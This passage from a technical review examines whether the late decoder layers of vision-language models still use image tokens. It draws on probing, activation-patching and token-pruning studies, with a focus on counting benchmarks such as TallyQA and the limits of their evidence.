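The damage disappeared by the last layer. It should have been similar at every depth if probe accuracy measured how much the model depends on a state. LLaVA's small losses are weak evidence of how much it used the states, because it answered only 31.3 per cent of these questions correctly to begin with, and guessing would give 20 per cent.

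The damage from pruning doesn't always shrink steadily with depth. On questions about the colour of an arrow, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 28.8 points when image tokens were pruned on entry to the decoder, 30.7 when they were pruned halfway through, and none when they were pruned just before the last layer. The second half of the decoder must still have used those image positions for colour, even though the model could do without most of the shape information by then.

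A difference of zero could also mean that both interventions did equal harm. For one property, the number of arrows, the absolute scores rule this out. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.8 per cent with no intervention. With patches corrupted just before the last layer, it scored 83.9 per cent when they were the probe's best patches and 83.8 per cent when they were random ones.

These results are good evidence that the last layer doesn't need the image positions for these questions. They are much weaker evidence about the rest of the last third, because the researchers tested no depth between layers 18 and 35. Corrupting the states at the image positions after layer 24 would show whether any of the last 12 layers still need them.

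The intervention also cannot show whether the model uses a visual detail if its accuracy is already close to chance. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 53.9 per cent on the direction of an arrow, where guessing would score 50 per cent, so corruption could barely lower its accuracy. Probes could still decode the direction above chance from some of the model's internal states.

Yoshida and colleagues repeated the tests on edited flowcharts. For node colour, the damage in Qwen3-VL-8B again fell with depth, from 44.0 points on entry to 29.8 halfway through and 0.1 just before the last layer. They don't claim the findings extend to real diagrams in general, and they note that their linear probes may miss information spread over several positions.

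### Visual detail at text positions

Visual detail that a probe finds in a deep layer is more likely to be in use if it sits at a text position than at an image position, because the model produces its next word from the state at the last position. In the diagram study, probe accuracy rose sharply at the words that named the node or arrow being asked about. Those positions seem to collect the relevant detail from the image once the question has identified it.

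Information can also disappear from text positions. On flowcharts, probes could read an arrow's direction there only in intermediate layers. Later layers must have removed that detail or changed it into a form that a linear probe couldn't read. Even information at the last prompt position may not determine the answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the correct count was often readable there before the model gave a wrong but more familiar one.

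*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) looked for the correct answer in the middle layers of models that had answered POPE's yes-or-no questions wrongly. Instead of training a probe, Zhang applied each model's output matrix to the state at the last text position in those layers. The correct answer was the top-ranked word in at least one of these layers in 74.5 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5 per cent of InternVL3-8B's.

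Zhang then tested these states with activation patching. For each error, he chose a question that had the opposite correct answer and that the model had answered correctly. He copied a middle-layer state from that run into the failed one and checked whether the model gave the correct answer. He tried the first position in the sequence, the last visual token and the last text position. At any one layer and position, patching corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen and at most one of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer doesn't causally affect the model's final answer.

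The design can't support that conclusion for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" and the model says "no". Then the correct answer to the second question must be "no", and the model must have given it. Copying the state from that question pushes the model towards the wrong answer it was already giving, so we would expect no correction even if the state completely controlled the output.

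Zhang's results also give reason to doubt that the middle layers had encoded the correct answer. The correct answer was at the top of the middle-layer rankings in 95 to 100 per cent of cases where the model wrongly said "no", but in fewer than 5 per cent of cases where it wrongly said "yes". Middle layers that favoured "yes" whatever the picture showed would produce the same pattern.

A more informative test would start with questions that the model answers correctly. If copying a state from a "no" run into a "yes" run changed the answer to "no", that state would have affected the answer. The experimenter could then check whether the effect occurs at the layers where applying the output matrix reveals the answer.

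Zhang also patched individual attention heads, and most had no effect. In Qwen, no patch corrected an error. He reports 12,600 runs for that test, but the numbers he gives for layers, positions, heads and examples multiply to 100,800. The exception was a head in layer 20 of 28 in InternVL3, where patching corrected 13 of 50 errors. In a second sample it corrected 16 of 50, but patching in random noise of the same size corrected seven and patching in zeros corrected five, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the head. Only 0.3 per cent of the head's attention went to visual tokens. Zhang limits his negative result to standard patching and says that a finer method could overturn it.

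### Where to change an answer

The difference between readable and useful states matters most for correcting a model. Rajaram and colleagues tried to change what LLaVA-NeXT-7B described by editing its image states. They subtracted the average state for one class of picture from the average for another and added the difference at every image position. When they shifted the states for a farm scene with hay bales towards "pizza", for instance, the model described a picnic.

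These edits worked best in early to middle layers and became less effective in deeper layers, even though probes could still identify the class there. Edits based on the language model's representations of the class names did no better than random edits, so a direction that has the right meaning in text may have no useful effect at image positions.

The researchers also set all the image states to zero at different layers. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 of 32 barely affected their coherence. Coherence is a coarse measure, because a fluent description of the wrong object can still score well. The fading effect of the edits is more relevant evidence, because the score for the edits measured whether the content of the description changed.

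If the question positions have collected the shirt's colour by layer 20, a probe can still read "yellow" from the shirt patches at layer 30, even though deleting those patches can leave the answer unchanged. Editing them at layer 30 would not correct a wrong answer either. To find a layer where the colour affects the answer, a researcher has to change the colour in the hidden states at several depths and see where the answer changes too. That may not be the layer where a probe reads the colour most accurately.

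## Does the conclusion hold for counting?

Deleting three-quarters of the visual tokens only slightly reduces accuracy on TallyQA, a benchmark of counting questions, even though a model can't count objects it has no trace of. When Endo and colleagues used FastV to delete that many tokens after layer 3 of 32, accuracy fell from 59.3 to 57.1 per cent, a relative loss of 3.7 per cent. Part of that loss came from FastV's bias towards the bottom of the image, since keeping evenly spaced patches instead gave 58.1 per cent.

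Most TallyQA questions have very small numbers as answers, and part of the image is often enough to tell one dog from two. For larger counts, how much pruning hurts probably depends on whether it removes the tokens before or after the model has moved the count to a text position. After that, the late layers still have to turn the count into a number.

### What a TallyQA score measures

*TallyQA* (Acharya, Kafle and Kanan, 2018) contains 287,907 counting questions about photographs. Simple questions, such as "How many dogs are there?", require only detecting objects. Complex ones, such as "How many dogs are eating?", also require checking what each object is like or what it is doing. The questions imported from other datasets have answers from 0 to 15, but large answers are rare.

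Most answers in TallyQA are small numbers, as two of its baselines show. Judging by their names, Guess-1 always answers "one" and Guess-2 always answers "two". Guess-1 is right on 53.5 per cent of the simple test questions and 43.9 per cent of the complex ones, while Guess-2 is right on 24.5 and 15.9 per cent. That would make one or two the correct answer to 78 per cent of the simple questions and about 60 per cent of the complex ones. *PaliGemma* (2024), which introduces a vision-language model, also notes that TallyQA is heavily skewed towards 0, 1 and 2, and that many of its labels are unreliable.

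Always answering "one" would therefore score between 44 and 54 per cent, depending on how a test mixes the two kinds of question. The unpruned model of Endo and colleagues scores 59.3, only 6 to 15 points higher. FastV's loss of 2.2 points is between 14 and 38 per cent of that margin.

The model uses the image, because its score dropped substantially when Endo and colleagues removed the whole picture. But it needs little information about where things are. When they shuffled the positions of the image tokens in FEATHER, their pruning method, its TallyQA score fell from 59.1 to 55.7, while its average localisation score fell from 39.3 to 5.3. Counting many similar objects should depend more on position than TallyQA does, since the model has to determine whether two neighbouring patches show one object or two.

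FastV's counting result on MME is no stronger. LLaVA-1.5-13B's score didn't change when Chen and colleagues deleted half of its visual tokens, but MME's questions are yes-or-no, and a rough count is often enough to accept or reject a number. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether it was true that an image contained K objects, for every K from 0 to 100. The model accepted a range of numbers, which was narrow for a few clearly visible umbrellas but wide and unstable in harder scenes. Pruning could therefore make a model's count less exact without changing its answer to a yes-or-no question.

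Models also represent small counts most distinctly. When Che and colleagues projected the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B onto two dimensions, images with one to four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger counts increasingly overlapped. Losing some information should matter more for these larger counts, because their representations are already harder to tell apart.

### Ten small objects

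Suppose that an image contains ten objects, each covering four visual tokens, and that an experimenter keeps a random quarter of the tokens. The probability that an object loses all four of its tokens is about

0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32

so on average about three of the ten objects disappear completely. The probability that every object keeps at least one token is about

(1 − 0.75⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

This probability depends strongly on the number of objects and their size:

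| Number of objects | 4 tokens each, 75% deleted | 16 tokens each, 75% deleted | 4 tokens each, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 47% | 98% | 88% |
| 5 | 15% | 95% | 72% |
| 10 | 2% | 90% | 52% |

Pruning nearly always leaves some tokens for each of one or two large dogs, but almost never for every one of ten distant birds. A model can therefore still do well on a benchmark with mostly small counts at a pruning ratio that would make exact counting of ten small objects nearly impossible.

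The example is close to a real test set from Che and colleagues, which has white images, 336 pixels square, with one to ten black dots that are eight pixels wide. Each dot is in the centre of a 28-pixel square. In LLaVA-1.5, four patches meet at that point, so each dot covers part of four visual tokens. Qwen2.5-VL merges four patches into one token, so at this resolution each dot falls within a single token. For an image with ten dots, a random quarter of Qwen2.5-VL's tokens would include all ten less than one time in a million.

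The calculation ignores the information that patches exchange in the image encoder. Because of this exchange, a blank patch that survives pruning may contain information about a dot or about how crowded the picture is. In Huang and Chang's counting classifier, for example, the state of one square contained information about an object elsewhere in the image.

Such traces should help more with a rough estimate than with an exact count. If two surviving patches both contain a trace of a bird, the model still has to determine whether both traces come from the same bird. Acharya and colleagues similarly suggested that averaging image features in older networks might destroy the information needed to count objects.

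No pruning experiment seems to have been published on larger counts or on images with a controlled number of objects, which would directly test how much the encoder helps. *QMoP* (2026) comes close with VTCBench, a benchmark for methods that reduce the number of visual tokens, but VTCBench combines counting with spatial relations in one category. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) uses synthetic images with up to 50 objects, but it changes how much attention the visual tokens receive in individual decoder layers rather than deleting the tokens.

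*PaliGemma* introduces CountBenchQA, a suitable set of images with labels that people have checked. It has 60 images for each count from 2 to 10, so always giving the same answer would score only 11 per cent. An experimenter could delete visual tokens at several depths and report the errors separately for each count.

### How a count reaches the answer

Without such a test, the best evidence about when a model needs the image to count comes from activation patching. Che and colleagues used 100 pairs of dot images. The images in each pair had different numbers of dots but otherwise had the same layout. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 decoder layers, to answer with only the number, so that the first word it generated was the count.

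For a pair of images with three and five dots, they patched states from the five-dot run into the three-dot run, one layer and one group of positions at a time. The overwrite rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes to the other image's count.

Replacing the states at all the image positions had a strong effect before layer 15, but the effect then dropped sharply. Meanwhile, the last prompt token's influence grew, peaking at layer 23. Che and colleagues conclude that the count moves from the image positions to the last token over layers 15 to 22. Replacing the states at the question's words had almost no effect at any layer, so the count seems to go directly to the last token. Salazar and colleagues found a similar direct route in Qwen3-VL-4B when it named an object.

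Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but LLaVA-1.5-7B did not. Its image positions also lost influence with depth, but the last prompt token didn't take over. Che and colleagues suggest that training left this part of the model underdeveloped. LLaVA answered correctly on only 24 per cent of the dot images, compared with 76 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it may not have formed a reliable count that could move to the last token. Many of the pruning experiments use LLaVA-1.5, so this difference limits how well the patching results explain them.

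### Why a readable count isn't enough

Che and colleagues object to counting studies that rely mainly on probes. They argue that with simple synthetic images, a linear probe can exceed 99 per cent accuracy before the vision-language model has processed the input. For example, if the images show identical black dots, the amount of black is proportional to the number of dots, so a linear probe could count them by adding up the black.

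They also trained their own probe on the average state of only the image tokens that contained objects. This removes the shortcut, because ten identical dots have the same average state as one dot unless each dot's state also contains information about the others. The probe's accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23.

Che and colleagues take this as support for their account of how the count moves. But it also means the count becomes easier to read from the image positions over the same layers in which those positions lose influence on the answer. The language model may be improving a representation it hardly uses.

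### Larger counts may need more layers

In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) found a similar switch in models they had fine-tuned to count. Their images contained one to nine coloured shapes on a black background. They replaced the image states at one layer with those from an image with a different number of the same shape, using 5,184 pairs.

They report how often the model keeps its original answer, so a low value, like a high overwrite rate, means that the image positions still matter. Their measure is also less specific than the overwrite rate. If the original image has three stars and the other has five, an answer of "four" lowers the score as much as "five", although only "five" would show that the model had adopted the other image's count.

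The models almost never kept their original answers in the early and middle layers, but nearly always did in the final layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the switch came around layers 18 to 22, which overlaps with the range that Che and colleagues found. The fine-tuning could have moved the switch, since it changed the language model's attention weights, but in both experiments the image positions mattered little in the last few layers.

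When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered directly with a number, the switch was gradual, and its depth also depended on the number of objects. Alghisi and colleagues suggest that larger counts may need more layers. If so, an engineer who can safely remove the image at one layer when the model counts two objects may have to wait until a later layer when it counts nine. Most answers in TallyQA are small numbers, so using it to choose the layer could make the late layers look less dependent on the image than they are.

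### Deleting the image before or after the switch

These results predict that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's counting accuracy should collapse if all the visual tokens are deleted after layer 10, because the count is still mainly at the image positions. Deleting them after layer 23 should hardly change accuracy, because the last prompt token already holds what the answer depends on. Between these layers, the loss of accuracy should depend on how many objects the image contains.

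The early deletion could do less harm than this if text positions hold a second copy of the count that the model normally ignores. Salazar and colleagues found such a copy for object names.

FastV deletes tokens long before the switch, so its TallyQA result shows only that the remaining image tokens can usually carry a small count through the next dozen layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last third of the decoder starts around layer 20, but the switch may continue until layer 22. The patching results therefore support the claim that roughly the last five or six layers don't read the image, while the first few late layers could still be reading it.

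### What the late layers do with the count

Even where the reading claim holds, the late layers still help produce the answer. Che and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the state at the last prompt position after each layer. The correct number first entered the ten highest-ranked words between layers 19 and 26, but it ranked first only at layers 27 and 28. Replacing the state at that position had the greatest effect at layer 23, so the state already contained the information that determined the count several layers before the number ranked first.

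To find out which components contribute to the answer, they patched one attention head at a time. A head's importance is how much this changes the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. Of the model's 784 heads, 43 had an importance above 0.05, and the three most important were all in layer 26. The table compares them with three heads from the layers where the count moves:

| Head | Importance | Attention to the image | Share of that attention on the dots | Decoded output gives the correct count |
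|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 1 | 0.393 | 90.3% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Layer 18, head 10 | 0.521 | 93.7% | 12.9% | 3% |
| Layer 19, head 17 | 0.098 | 94.2% | 48.1% | 5% |
| Layer 26, head 24 | 0.792 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 53% |
| Layer 26, head 25 | 0.716 | 31.4% | 2.3% | 77% |
| Layer 26, head 26 | 0.801 | 3.4% | 3.2% | 55% |

The three earlier heads attend mostly to the image, but their outputs rarely decode to the correct number. Head 26 in layer 26 attends almost entirely to text, and its output often decodes correctly. Che and colleagues conclude that late heads like this one combine counting information that earlier layers have placed at text positions.

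The other two heads in layer 26 fit this description less well, because about 30 per cent of their attention goes to the image. But hardly any of that attention goes to the dots, and the layer-by-layer patching suggests that the image positions no longer determine the count by that layer. Deleting the visual tokens just before layer 26 would show whether these heads depend on them.

The last column is weaker evidence than the importance scores. Che and colleagues decode a head's output with HeadLens, which passes the output through a matrix trained to predict the model's final answer from that layer's attention output. Unlike patching, this method can reveal information that the model doesn't use.

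This is the most direct evidence so far against the use claim. The patched heads receive a count that came from an image, and changing their output in layer 26 of 28 changes how strongly the model favours one number over another. A model that skipped its late layers would probably fail to output the count even if the last prompt token already contained it.

It is less certain whether the late layers combine partial evidence into a count or turn a finished count into a word such as "five". Some of the heads involved aren't specific to counting. Che and colleagues listed the 20 most important heads for each of several tasks and found that counting shared a substantial part of its list with visual reasoning tasks, whereas the list for identifying colours overlapped little with the others. Late heads that handle quantities in general would fit this result, but the comparison covers heads from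 all layers.

Alghisi and colleagues show that a model can find the objects in an image and still give the wrong count. They trained models to write the coordinates of each object before giving the count. On images with 10 to 18 objects, more than in training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the correct number of coordinates 95 per cent of the time but gave the correct count only 46 per cent of the time.

When a model writes down each object's coordinates before counting, it takes the count from those coordinates. With images of up to nine objects, the researchers supplied the correct coordinates and replaced the picture with a black one, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 1.3 points. Removing one coordinate lowered accuracy by more than 80 points. An engineer could probably delete the image once the coordinates are complete, but deleting it earlier might reduce accuracy more than in direct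 counting, because the model has to locate every object first. These experiments don't show which layers count the coordinates.

An experimenter could test what the late layers receive by copying a state between two runs with different questions. In the first run, the model would process an image of five dots with the question "How many dots are there?" The experimenter would copy the last prompt token's state at layer 23 into a second run, which has an image of three dots and the question "Are there more than four dots?" If the second run's answer became "yes", the state would contain a quantity that the late layers can still compare with another number. If the answer became "five", the earlier layers would already have determined the output, and the late layers would mainly be converting it into words.
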